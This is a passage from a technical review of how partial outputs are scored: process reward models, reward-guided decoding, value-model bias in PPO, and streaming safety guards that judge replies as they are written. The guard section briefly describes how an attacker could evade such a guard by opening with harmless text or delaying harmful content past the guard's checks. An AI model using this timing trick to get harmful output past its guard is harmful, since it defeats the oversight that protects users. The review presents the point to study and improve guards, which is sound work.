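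This worked reasonably well while models rarely went back over their work. Newer reasoning models write long chains in which they test an idea, notice a problem and change course, so a solution may contain several errors and still be sound by the end. Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on solutions with right answers, some with no errors and others with errors that the model had corrected. The share accepted as correct was lower for solutions with corrected errors than for those with none, falling from 98% to 88% for one PRM, from 93% to 59% for another, and from 79% to 27% for the third.

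They replaced the first-error rule with two others. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on a mistake is also incorrect. Under *error cessation*, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is correct. The rules give the following labels to a short invented chain that has to find $x^2+1$ from $3x+4=13$:

| Step | First-error label | Does the text contain an error? | Propagation and cessation |
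|---|---|---|---|
| $3x = 9$ | Correct | No | Correct |
| So $x = 2$ | Incorrect | Yes | Incorrect |
| Then $x^2+1 = 5$ | Left out | Yes | Incorrect |
| But $3 \times 2 + 4$ is 10, so $x = 3$ | Left out | Yes | Correct |
| Then $x^2+1 = 10$ | Left out | Yes | Correct |

Yang and colleagues gave these rules to OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Human checkers accepted 96% of its labels, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. A PRM trained on o1's labels scored 0.83 for judging individual steps, against 0.77 for the best existing PRM. Some of that lead arises because o1 and human annotators also labeled the test set, and because the older PRMs had learned a different rule.

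A fairer comparison trained two PRMs on the same solutions with different labels. On 500 MATH problems with 64 candidates each, the PRM trained with the new labels chose a right answer 78.6% of the time, and the one trained with rollout labels did so 76.0% of the time. Labeling the nearly one million steps in these solutions with eight rollouts each took about 23,000 A100 GPU hours.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the steps after the first error were worth keeping. Leaving them out lowered accuracy on MATH from 79.2% to 78.0%, but adding other solutions to restore the number of labeled steps removed the difference. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, accuracy was still higher with the full labels, at 23% against 17%, but that is a difference of only two problems out of 30. Most of the measured benefit therefore seems to come from having more labels per solution.

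Xie and colleagues kept the rollouts but changed how they counted them. When a rollout reaches the right answer, a language model checks whether it did so by revising the step in question. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In the addition problem, a rollout that recounts the multiples of 3 would no longer count in favor of the miscount. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, label accuracy rose to between 67% and 69% across the seven completers.

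The revision check cannot help when a step is correct but every rollout from it fails. For those cases, a PRM was trained, labels that differed sharply from its scores were replaced, and the PRM was trained again. The average ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 with the revision check and 57.4 after retraining. Best-of-8 accuracy with plain rollout labels was 71.5%, lower than the 72.7% that the answering model achieved with a single attempt. It rose to 74.7% with the revision check and 75.9% after retraining, about equal to the 75.8% from taking the most common answer.

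### The case for permanent errors

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, defend the older view that a chain with an error in it stays wrong. They label prefixes instead of steps, with $y(z) = 1$ if the prefix contains an error. If $z_t$ is the prefix after $t$ steps, then

$$y(z_{t+1}) \geq y(z_t)$$

They call this *error monotonicity*. It follows from the definition, since adding text to a prefix does not remove an error from it. A solution is then only as good as its weakest step. Under this definition, no one has to judge steps that build on a mistake, and the labels do not depend on what any model writes next. Jia and colleagues object to rollouts because later failures can lower the score of an earlier step that was correct.

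Their training method needs only the final answers. The PRM estimates the probability $p_t$ that each prefix contains an error, and a weighted average of these estimates has to predict whether the answer is wrong:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ gives the highest estimates more weight. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the result is 0.52 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.87 at $\alpha = 0.2$. Taking the maximum would match the definition more closely, but it failed in training. Because the final prefix contains the whole solution, the PRM learned to give every other prefix a low estimate and became an outcome reward model.

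The method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench when trained on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions, compared with 27.8 for hard rollout labels on the same solutions. Two of the other methods did better on the hardest problems. The result is good evidence that rollout labels can be worse than no step labels for finding errors. It does not settle how to treat corrections, because ProcessBench also tests only for the first error.

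Jia and colleagues make a large concession for self-correcting chains by proposing to remove whatever the model has retracted and score only the *active derivation*, the steps on which the current conclusion still rests. In the invented chain, this would drop $x = 2$ and its consequence and keep the rest, so the score would recover at the fourth step, as it does under error cessation. The two camps then differ mainly in where retractions are recognized. Yang and colleagues leave this to the labels, while Jia and colleagues leave it to a rewriting step before scoring, which they describe only in principle and have not tested.

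The better view depends on the use. Someone publishing a proof needs to know about every error in it. A beam search that treats errors as permanent would discard the invented chain at its second step, two steps before the model corrects the error.

### Why there is no equivalent of perfect play

Every chess position is won, drawn or lost under perfect play, regardless of who is playing, so Beal could count the true results of a whole endgame. The closest counterpart in reasoning is viability, meaning whether any continuation of a prefix reaches a correct answer. This is equivalent to minimax for a game in which White makes every move. But a language model can abandon a bad line of thought, unlike a chess player who has lost a queen, so nearly every prefix is viable.

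A useful forward-looking score must therefore specify which model completes the chain. Chess programs have a milder version of this problem. KnightCap, for example, risked overrating positions that were good only against weak opponents, but in chess, better players bring the learned values closer to the true result. In reasoning, a model that is good enough at noticing and repairing mistakes is about as likely to succeed from a flawed prefix as from the question alone, so its rollouts provide almost no information about the steps in the prefix.

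Chess has no real counterpart to the correctness of the steps so far, because a past blunder matters only through the position it led to. A mistake in a reasoning chain stays in the text, where the model may detect it or build on it.

The target also determines which errors can occur where a search cuts off. A perfect correctness score gives the long addition full marks, because the likely failure is in steps the model has not yet written. A piece count taken before Black recaptures the queen omits the recapture in the same way. A value estimate should account for later failures, but the failures it reflects are those of the completer that supplied the labels. A PRM trained on completions from a model with poor arithmetic will give the long addition a low score even when the model doing the search has a calculator.

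## Reward models trained on finished text and applied to unfinished text

Stockfish's network learns mostly from quiet positions, and the quiescence search ensures that it rarely has to score any other kind. Developers of language models, by contrast, have often trained a reward model only on finished texts and then used it to score unfinished ones.

Many of these reward models learn from human preferences instead of answer keys. People compare two complete replies to the same prompt, and the model learns to give the preferred reply, $y_w$, a higher score than the other, $y_l$. The usual training rule minimizes the *Bradley–Terry loss*

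$$-\log \sigma\left(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $r$ is the score. A lead of two points means that the model expects people to prefer that reply about 88% of the time. The loss contains no term for half a reply.

### Choosing each token with a reward model

*Reward-guided decoding* uses such a model to steer a language model without retraining it. At each step, the language model proposes its $k$ most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the text so far with each candidate added, and the program combines the two opinions:

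$$\text{score}(v) = \log \pi(v \mid x, z) + \beta\, r(zv \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is the text so far, $v$ is a candidate token, $\pi$ is the language model's probability for it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the reward. The program either takes the candidate with the highest score or samples one with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. One small reward model can guide many language models this way, which takes much less compute than retraining each of them.

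ARGS (Khanov and colleagues, 2024) took its rewards from an ordinary model trained on full replies. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model may give any score to a partial reply. They treat a reply's score as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Training constrains only the total for the whole reply, so any way of dividing that total among the tokens fits the data equally well.

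For example, suppose the prompt asks whether 91 is prime, and the training data contain two replies. Both scorings below have a loss of 0.127 on this pair because they give the finished texts the same scores.

| Text | Scoring A | Scoring B |
|---|---|---|
| "No, it is 7 × 13." | 2 | 2 |
| "Yes, because it is odd." | 0 | 0 |
| "No" | 2 | 0 |
| "Yes" | 0 | 2 |

If the language model considers both first words equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the model starts with "No" 88% of the time under scoring A and 12% of the time under scoring B. Rashid and colleagues give a milder example, in which every prefix scores zero and the full reward is given at the last token. The reward then gives the decoder no guidance in choosing any earlier token.

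The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a trained network may behave differently. It uses the same weights for prefixes and full texts, so some of what it learns about one may carry over to the other. Rashid and colleagues tested this with 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They left ten pairs whole and cut ten each to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is about chance. These figures are rough because the samples are small. People also find fragments hard to compare, so agreement would probably fall somewhat even if the model scored prefixes well.

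### Inherited labels and best extensions

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, also trains the reward model on prefixes. It cuts both replies in a pair to the same length and assumes that the preferred reply has the better beginning. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores then gives the probability that a reply starting with one beats a reply starting with the other. The score is therefore a kind of value estimate for prefixes continued by the people or models that wrote the training replies.

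On Reddit summaries, a separate full-text reward model gave PARGS an average score of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS. Part of that gain came from sampling tokens instead of always taking the top one, since PARGS without sampling scored 2.06. Fine-tuning the language model with reinforcement learning, which takes much more compute, reached 2.41. In a dialogue task, PARGS led ARGS by only 0.09, well within the noise.

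Labels inherited from finished replies can mislead when a good beginning often has a bad ending. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four replies, in which A beats B, and B beats both C and D. A, C and D share a beginning, and B begins differently. The shared beginning therefore loses two of its three comparisons, and the trained reward model scores it about 0.69 points below the beginning of B, even though only the shared beginning can lead to the best reply.

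Their new method, FaRMA, scores a prefix by its best extension:

$$V(z) = \max_v V(zv)$$

Applying this rule repeatedly gives a prefix the score of the best finished reply that starts with it, which is the viability measure $W$. $W$ is more informative with preference scores than with right-or-wrong marks, because a reply with a false start is usually worse than one without.

Training alternates between two steps. The first applies the Bradley–Terry loss to finished replies. The second, a form of temporal-difference learning, reduces the squared gap between a prefix's score and the highest score among its one-token extensions. The comparisons between finished replies keep the second step from giving every text the same score. A fixed weight for pieces prevented the same problem in Samuel's checkers program. The network returns scores for every next token at once, so finding the maximum takes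 a single pass.

The best-extension rule relies on the decoder finding the best extension. Suppose one prefix leads to a reply worth 6 or a reply worth −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to a reply worth 4. Their averages are 0 and 4, but their best extensions are worth 6 and 4. Rashid and colleagues use this case to argue against scoring prefixes by their average, which is what a method called controlled decoding does. But the average is the right guide if the language model finishes the text alone. Suppose instead that the reward model keeps guiding it, and the good and bad continuations differ at the next token. If the later scores are accurate, guidance with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of the good continuation by $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, so the first prefix is the better choice.

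The 2025 paper compared the methods using small language models, with a separate reward model scoring the results.

| Method | Score for a prefix | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | None | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| ARGS | Full-text reward model | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Controlled decoding | Average over continuations | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| PARGS | Inherited labels | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| FaRMA | Best extension | 2.05 | 1.80 |

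The standard errors range from 0.12 to 0.19, so PARGS's lead over ARGS is no longer clear. FaRMA's lead on summaries is more convincing, and FaRMA needed about 107 model calls per summary, compared with more than 640 for the three other guided methods. But FaRMA differs from PARGS in both network design and scoring rule, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The full-text model also did better than no guidance, so its scores on prefixes are probably not pure noise.

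### Value models that start out as reward models

The same mismatch can do more harm in training, where its effects accumulate. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which a language model writes answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat tokens that led to a higher reward than expected. A value model predicts the expected reward at every token. Developers commonly initialize the value model from a trained reward model, because both turn a text into a number.

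*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance study, found that this practice fails when models write long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The program that checked the answers scored only the final result and did not favor short solutions, so they suspected that the value model was the cause.

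The reward model had learned to score a text at the token that marks its end. It tended to score earlier tokens lower because the text up to that point was less complete. These scores are wrong as value estimates, since a sound solution that is 10% complete may be just as likely to succeed as one that is 90% complete. The estimated value rises as the answer gets longer, even when the answer has become no more likely to succeed, and PPO treats each rise as evidence of a good token.

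PPO usually estimates a token's advantage with the same kind of decaying sum as TD($\lambda$):

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, $V$ is its estimated value, $T$ is the length of the answer, and $r_t$ is the reward, which is zero until the last token. $\lambda$ is often set to 0.95.

Suppose the estimated value rises by 0.001 with every token and reaches 0 just before the end. The final difference is then +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For a token that comes $d$ tokens before the last, the advantage is

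$$\hat{A} = 0.001\left(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^{d-1}\right) \pm 0.95^d = 0.02\left(1 - 0.95^d\right) \pm 0.95^d$$

| Tokens before the last, $d$ | Part due to rising values | Advantage if the answer is right | Advantage if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.008 | +0.607 | −0.591 |
| 50 | 0.018 | +0.095 | −0.058 |
| 100 | 0.020 | +0.026 | +0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | +0.020 | +0.020 |

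A reward 100 tokens away is discounted to $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ of its original size, less than a third of the false gain from rising values. Every token more than about 77 tokens from the end has a positive advantage even when the answer is wrong, and at 1,000 tokens the result makes no practical difference.

In this simplified case, the false gain levels off after about 100 tokens. In the real model, Yuan and colleagues found that the earlier a token came, the more its advantage was biased upward. They argue that training therefore favored early tokens and made answers shorter. The best support for this explanation is that the shortening no longer occurred after the value model was corrected.

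The decay also makes the value model's bias hard to correct. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the training target for a token far from the end consists almost entirely of the model's own later estimates, which have the same bias. This part of the problem gets worse as answers get longer, so it is a curse of horizon. The low scores for early tokens arise separately, because the reward model was never trained to score unfinished text. Berliner's examples involve a decisive event beyond a cut-off, but neither of these faults requires one.

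### Correcting the value model

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO and called the result value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). In *value pretraining*, which comes before the main training, a fixed version of the language model writes answers and the value model learns to predict their final rewards. AlphaGo's value network learned similarly from games played by a fixed policy. *Decoupled* advantage estimation uses a different $\lambda$ for each model. The value model learns with $\lambda = 1$, so the final reward reaches every token at full strength, while the language model keeps $\lambda$ at 0.95 or 0.99 to limit noise.

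Both changes are necessary. With $\lambda = 1$ and the uncorrected value model, the false gains in the example above would add up to 1.0 over 1,000 tokens, as much as the reward. With a corrected value model but $\lambda = 1$ for both models, accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, was 29.4%, and it rose to 41.9% when the language model used $\lambda = 0.99$.

Yuan and colleagues summarize their result as an increase from 5.6% to 49.0% on AIME, but the two figures come from different length limits. Ordinary PPO scored 5.6% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and VC-PPO scored 49.0% with a limit of about 16,000. At the shorter limit, VC-PPO scored 41.9%, still a very large improvement. GRPO, a popular method that compares several answers to the same problem instead of using a value model, scored 35.8% at that limit.

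Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended this work a month later. For the language model, they made $\lambda$ depend on the answer's length $\ell$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,\ell}$$

This gives 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. In a 10,000-token answer, the reward keeps about 82% of its strength at a distance of 100 tokens, instead of 0.6%. But it still fades over the whole answer, and only about $e^{-20}$ of it, or two billionths, remains at the first token, whatever the length. The early tokens still depend on the value model, so its accuracy matters as much as before.

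VAPO combined seven changes to PPO and scored 60% on AIME 2024. Removing them one at a time showed how much each contributed.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without decoupled estimation | 33% |
| VAPO without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45% |
| Full VAPO | 60% |

The other four changes each added between 5 and 14 points. The best earlier method without a value model, DAPO, had reached 50% with the same base model. Without value pretraining, VAPO collapsed just as ordinary PPO did, even with the six other changes. This is strong evidence that a reward model is a poor starting point for a value model in long reasoning. The results also show that a learned score for unfinished text can be very useful once its training matches its use.

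### Judging a reply while the model writes it

Companies also use models called *guards* to block harmful replies. Most guards judge a finished reply, but chatbots usually display text as they write it. The company must either delay the reply until the guard has checked all of it or risk showing harmful text. A *streaming* guard avoids this choice by judging the reply as the chatbot writes it.

A safety classifier trained only on full replies can still do well on partial ones. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, trained five classifiers on full replies from seven language models and tested them on beginnings of different lengths. Given the first 30% of a reply, the classifiers scored about 85–95% as high at separating harmful replies from safe ones as they did on the full text. The arbitrary scores that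 Rashid and colleagues' theorem permits mostly did not appear, probably because the first words of a reply often show whether the model is refusing or complying, whereas it is hard to tell from half a summary how good the rest will be.

But one of the five, Llama Guard, flagged almost every case when it saw only the prompt, even though it was the most accurate on full replies. So accuracy on finished text did not guarantee sensible scores before the reply began.

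Developers can also train a guard on partial replies, but this requires deciding where in a harmful reply the harm begins. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team labeled individual tokens automatically:

1. They took a reply already labeled unsafe or controversial and cut it off after each token.
2. Several language models continued each prefix to the end, and a full-text guard judged the results. A prefix passed this test if at least 85% of its continuations were unsafe or controversial.
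3. A large language model then judged the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what would come next.
4. The first token at which both tests indicated harm became the boundary. That token and all later ones received the reply's label, and earlier tokens counted as safe.

The team added the judge because rollouts can flag a harmless token as harmful. If a model tends to give harmful answers to a certain prompt, most continuations will be harmful even from a prefix such as "The". The rollouts estimate the value of a prefix, while the judge assesses the correctness of its text so far, and a prefix is labeled harmful only if the judge agrees. The guard therefore learns to detect harm that has already appeared, not to predict it.

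Treating every token after the boundary as unsafe also makes more sense here than in mathematics, because a model can correct a wrong calculation later in its answer but cannot take back dangerous instructions that someone has already read.

### Early alarms and false alarms

A streaming guard has many chances to raise a false alarm, because such guards typically count a reply as unsafe if they trigger at any point, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) explains. If a guard wrongly flags one safe token in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will stop 39% of safe replies that are 500 tokens long. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard therefore requires two flagged tokens in a row. With independent errors, that would reduce the share of safe replies stopped to about 0.05%. Errors on neighboring tokens are often related, so the benefit is probably much smaller. Overall, the streaming version scored about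 two points lower than the version that reads the full text.

Waiting for harm to appear can also mean stopping a reply too late. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) treat moderation as a value estimate, training a guard called StreamGuard to predict how harmful the rest of a reply is likely to be. For each training prefix, four language models wrote four continuations each, and the average harm score of these 16 became the label. The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no dangerous information yet, but it gets a high score because most continuations would. Labels inherited from the full reply would also catch this case, but they would mark a harmless opening such as "The" as unsafe whenever the reply turned out harmful.

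Of 813 unsafe replies, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence and missed 4.9% entirely. Qwen3Guard's streaming version flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe replies to prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 4.6%.

Kavumba and colleagues also tried replacing the average over the 16 continuations with the most or least harmful one.

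| Label for a prefix | Alarm on time | Late | Missed | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Least harmful continuation | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Scoring a partial reply by its most harmful continuation is like FaRMA's best-extension rule, with harm in place of quality. Compared with averaging over the continuations, it catches more harmful replies in time but stops 50% more safe ones. The better choice depends on whether it is worse to miss a harmful reply or to interrupt a safe one.

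Stopping early also saves computation. *SentGuard* (2026), which judges a reply sentence by sentence, cut generation by an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe reply, depending on the test set.

These tests provide little evidence about harm that appears late. In 91% of the replies used to measure StreamGuard's timing, the first sentence was harmful. Mishra and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows when a guard checks the text could make the model begin with a harmless introduction or delay the harmful part until after a check. A guard that stops checking after the first third of a reply would miss harm that appears later, much as a three-ply search misses a loss that a pawn sacrifice has delayed until the fifth ply.

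## How accuracy changes with distance from the answer

A score on an unfinished solution usually agrees better with the final result near the end of the solution than near the beginning. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured this on 23 problem sets, from grade-school word problems to the AIME competition. A Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters wrote the solutions, and a process reward model (PRM) of the same size, which Zhang and colleagues had trained on consensus-filtered labels, scored them. The correlation between the PRM's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

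The correlation also depended on the kind of problem. The PRM had been trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH, and its score for the last step had a correlation with correctness of 0.56 on GSM8K and 0.71 on MATH. On the 21 unfamiliar sets, the correlation averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.14 to 0.70. Going back from the last step, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems persisted until about 30 steps before the end, where both correlations were low.

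Cinquin and colleagues then compared ways of using the scores. Best-of-8 kept the complete solution with the highest last score. Greedy search kept only the best next step each time. Beam search kept four prefixes and sampled six next steps for each. Monte Carlo tree search ran every new branch to its end and used only the PRM's scores for finished answers. Greedy best-first search always extended the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree.

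| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 210 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Most common of eight answers | 71.4% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse than Best-of-8, but they used about 2.5 and 11 times as many tokens. Tree search's average was lower because of a single problem set, MMLU-STEM, without which it would lead Best-of-8 by 73.0% to 72.6%. Greedy best-first search reached a final answer in only 53% of cases, so its low accuracy mostly reflects unfinished solutions. If scores tend to fall as a solution gets longer, this method keeps returning to short prefixes.

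At least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct 79.8% of the time. Cinquin and colleagues take the PRM's failure to find more of these correct solutions as evidence that it estimates the value of prefixes poorly, but this gap reflects how well it chooses between finished answers. The two greedy searches are better evidence about prefixes. If the step scores are reliable, choosing from 20 candidates instead of six should help. It did not, perhaps because a larger set of candidates also contains more overrated steps.

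They conclude that the PRM becomes less reliable further from the answer. The falling correlation alone does not show this, because it would fall even if the PRM's scores were perfect.

### The correlation of a perfect score

A score is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the prefixes that score 0.7 lead to a right answer. Let $S$ be a calibrated score and $Y$ the final result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Then

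$$\text{Cov}(S,Y) = \mathbb{E}[SY] - \mathbb{E}[S]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[S^2] - \mathbb{E}[S]^2 = \text{Var}(S)$$

Dividing by both standard deviations gives

$$\text{corr}(S,Y) = \frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_Y}$$

Suppose half of all solutions are correct, which makes $\sigma_Y = 0.5$, and every score equals the prefix's true chance of success. The correlation then depends only on how widely the scores are spread.

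| Point in the solution | Scores, equally common | Standard deviation | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps before the end | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One step before the end | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Finished answer | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The correlation rises from 0.4 to 1 over the last ten steps, even though the scores contain no error at any point. The same uncertainty about future moves applied to AlphaGo's value network, whose error was largest in the opening. A small change in the spread of scores would be enough to produce the correlations that Cinquin and colleagues measured. If 70% of solutions are right, a calibrated score has a correlation of 0.5 when its standard deviation is 0.23, and 0.37 when it is 0.17.

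Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, use Bayes' rule to describe how true values spread out. If $q_t$ is the chance of success before a step, then

$$\frac{q_{t+1}}{1-q_{t+1}} = \frac{q_t}{1-q_t} \times \frac{P(\text{step} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{step} \mid \text{failure})}$$

If the chance of success is 0.5 and the model's next step is three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds rise from 1 to 3 and the chance rises to 0.75. A step that is equally common in both leaves the chance unchanged. As informative steps accumulate, the values move toward 0 or 1.

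For any score $v$ that depends only on the prefix, calibrated or not, the correlation with the result splits into two factors:

$$\text{corr}(v,Y) = \text{corr}(v,q) \times \frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_Y}$$

The first factor measures how well the score tracks the true values, and the second measures how predictable the result is from the prefix. If the second factor were 0.8 near the end and 0.4 ten steps earlier, as in the table, the measured correlations of 0.5 and 0.37 would imply first factors of 0.63 and 0.93. The PRM would then track the true values better at the earlier point. The real factors for this PRM are unknown because Cinquin and colleagues did not estimate the true values of the prefixes.

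Two other features of the test make the decline hard to interpret. Solutions averaged about ten steps, so the earlier measurement leaves out many short ones and probably has a higher proportion of hard problems. The PRM was trained to reward correct steps, so it should give a sound beginning the top score even if the model later makes a mistake. That lowers the correlation even though the PRM's score is correct.

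### Comparing scores with rollouts

To separate a scorer's errors from real uncertainty, researchers can run many rollouts from the same prefix. The average squared difference between a score and the final result has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(v-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(v-q)^2] + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

Only the first part is the scorer's error. In the example above, the second part is 0.21 ten steps before the end. A score of 0.5 for every prefix is useless, but its total would be 0.25, close to the perfect score's 0.21. The constant score would also be calibrated, so good calibration does not show that a score can tell prefixes apart.

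*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) therefore compares PRM scores with rollout success rates instead of single results, and also reports a version of the squared error that counts only overestimates. Overestimates are common, according to *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) and *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026). They are expected from a PRM that scores correctness, because a prefix without errors, such as the long addition, can still have a low chance of success.

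This requires many rollouts. At a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with eight rollouts and 0.03 with 256. Some newer PRMs, such as the one in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), also estimate how reliable their own scores are.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model on MATH with PPO. They compared the value model's estimate after each reasoning step with the average of 256 rollouts from the same prefix. The share of estimates within 0.05 of that average started low and rose to about 65% during training.

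They also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the value model gave its highest score to the one with the best rollout average. Its accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from guessing for most of training and improved only slightly. Estimates from a few new rollouts, nine by default, found the best step much more reliably, so the steps differed enough for a better scorer to rank them.

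A value model can predict many final results just by recognizing hard problems, which does not help it choose between steps. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in a value model that looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in final results. The researchers took eight solutions to each of 128 problems, cut them at various lengths, and measured how often a prefix of a right solution scored higher than a prefix of a wrong one. After 256 tokens, this happened about 96% of the time across all problems, but only about half the time for solutions to the same problem. The same-problem figure rose to 84% at 4,096 tokens. Because this test used final results, the poor early ranking may mostly reflect real uncertainty, as two attempts can look much alike after 256 tokens.

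Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the value model's error grew later in the solution, which seems to contradict the rising correlation in the Qwen test. They suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the value model can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. But a scorer whose estimates barely change could produce both patterns:

| Point in the solution | True values | Scores | Correlation with the result | Average error |
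|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps before the end | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| One step before the end | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Here the scorer always ranks better prefixes higher, but its predictions do not become more confident as the evidence grows. Their correlation with the result improves, while their error triples.

### Newer value models

Later tests have found value models that behave much like this. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, estimated true values at 19 points in each of 64 answers, with 128 to 256 rollouts per point. The true values often jumped between neighboring points while the value model's estimates stayed nearly flat. They trace this partly to the training loss. Every prefix of an answer has the same target, its final result $R$, so the average loss over an answer of $T$ tokens is

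$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

where $\bar v$ is the average estimate for that answer. The last term penalizes any change in the estimate within the answer. With unlimited data, the true values would still give the lowest loss, because continuations of the same prefix would have different results. In practice, a value model sees most long prefixes only once.

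Training on three widely spaced points per answer reduced the error by 36% at 30% of the answer's length, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. This supports the explanation, but the penalty cannot be the only cause. Training on three randomly placed points should also weaken the penalty, yet it left the language model slightly less accurate than ordinary PPO did.

In *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues tested only whether a value model gets the direction of a change right. Its accuracy was 50.3% at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. One response contained the false claim that an equation had only one solution. The success rate of the rollouts fell by 0.992, but the value model's estimate rose by 0.036. As in the ball problem, the decisive mistake was already in the text, so finding it required no further search.

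Small changes in value are hard to measure even with many rollouts, which could push accuracy on such a test toward 50%. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a fixed language model and counted only changes larger than the estimated noise. An ordinary value model was still right only 51.2% of the time. Their design, which adds up a contribution from each token in the form of Bayes' rule above, was right 53.9% of the time.

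In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) repeated the step-ranking test with value models pretrained in the way that prevented PPO's collapse in the ByteDance study. They compared a standard value model, which returns a number directly, with one that first writes out its reasoning.

| Candidate steps | Guessing | Standard value model | Value model that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
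| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The standard model was better than guessing but missed the best of eight steps about 80% of the time. Enlarging it from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters hardly reduced its error, whereas the reasoning version did improve with size. Shan and colleagues argue that a single pass through a network may not allow enough computation to estimate a value, a limit that also applies to look-ahead inside a chess network.

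General ability did not guarantee accurate value estimates either. When Shan and colleagues told GPT-5 the size and average success rate of the model writing the solution, its squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for an 8-billion-parameter value model trained on the solution-writing model's results. GPT-5 may be better at mathematics, but it had not learned how often this particular model recovers from mistakes.

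These tests are strong evidence that value models make errors within a solution that uncertainty about what comes next does not explain. They do not measure the errors of the Qwen PRM, which was trained differently and for a different target.

### Scores taken halfway through a step

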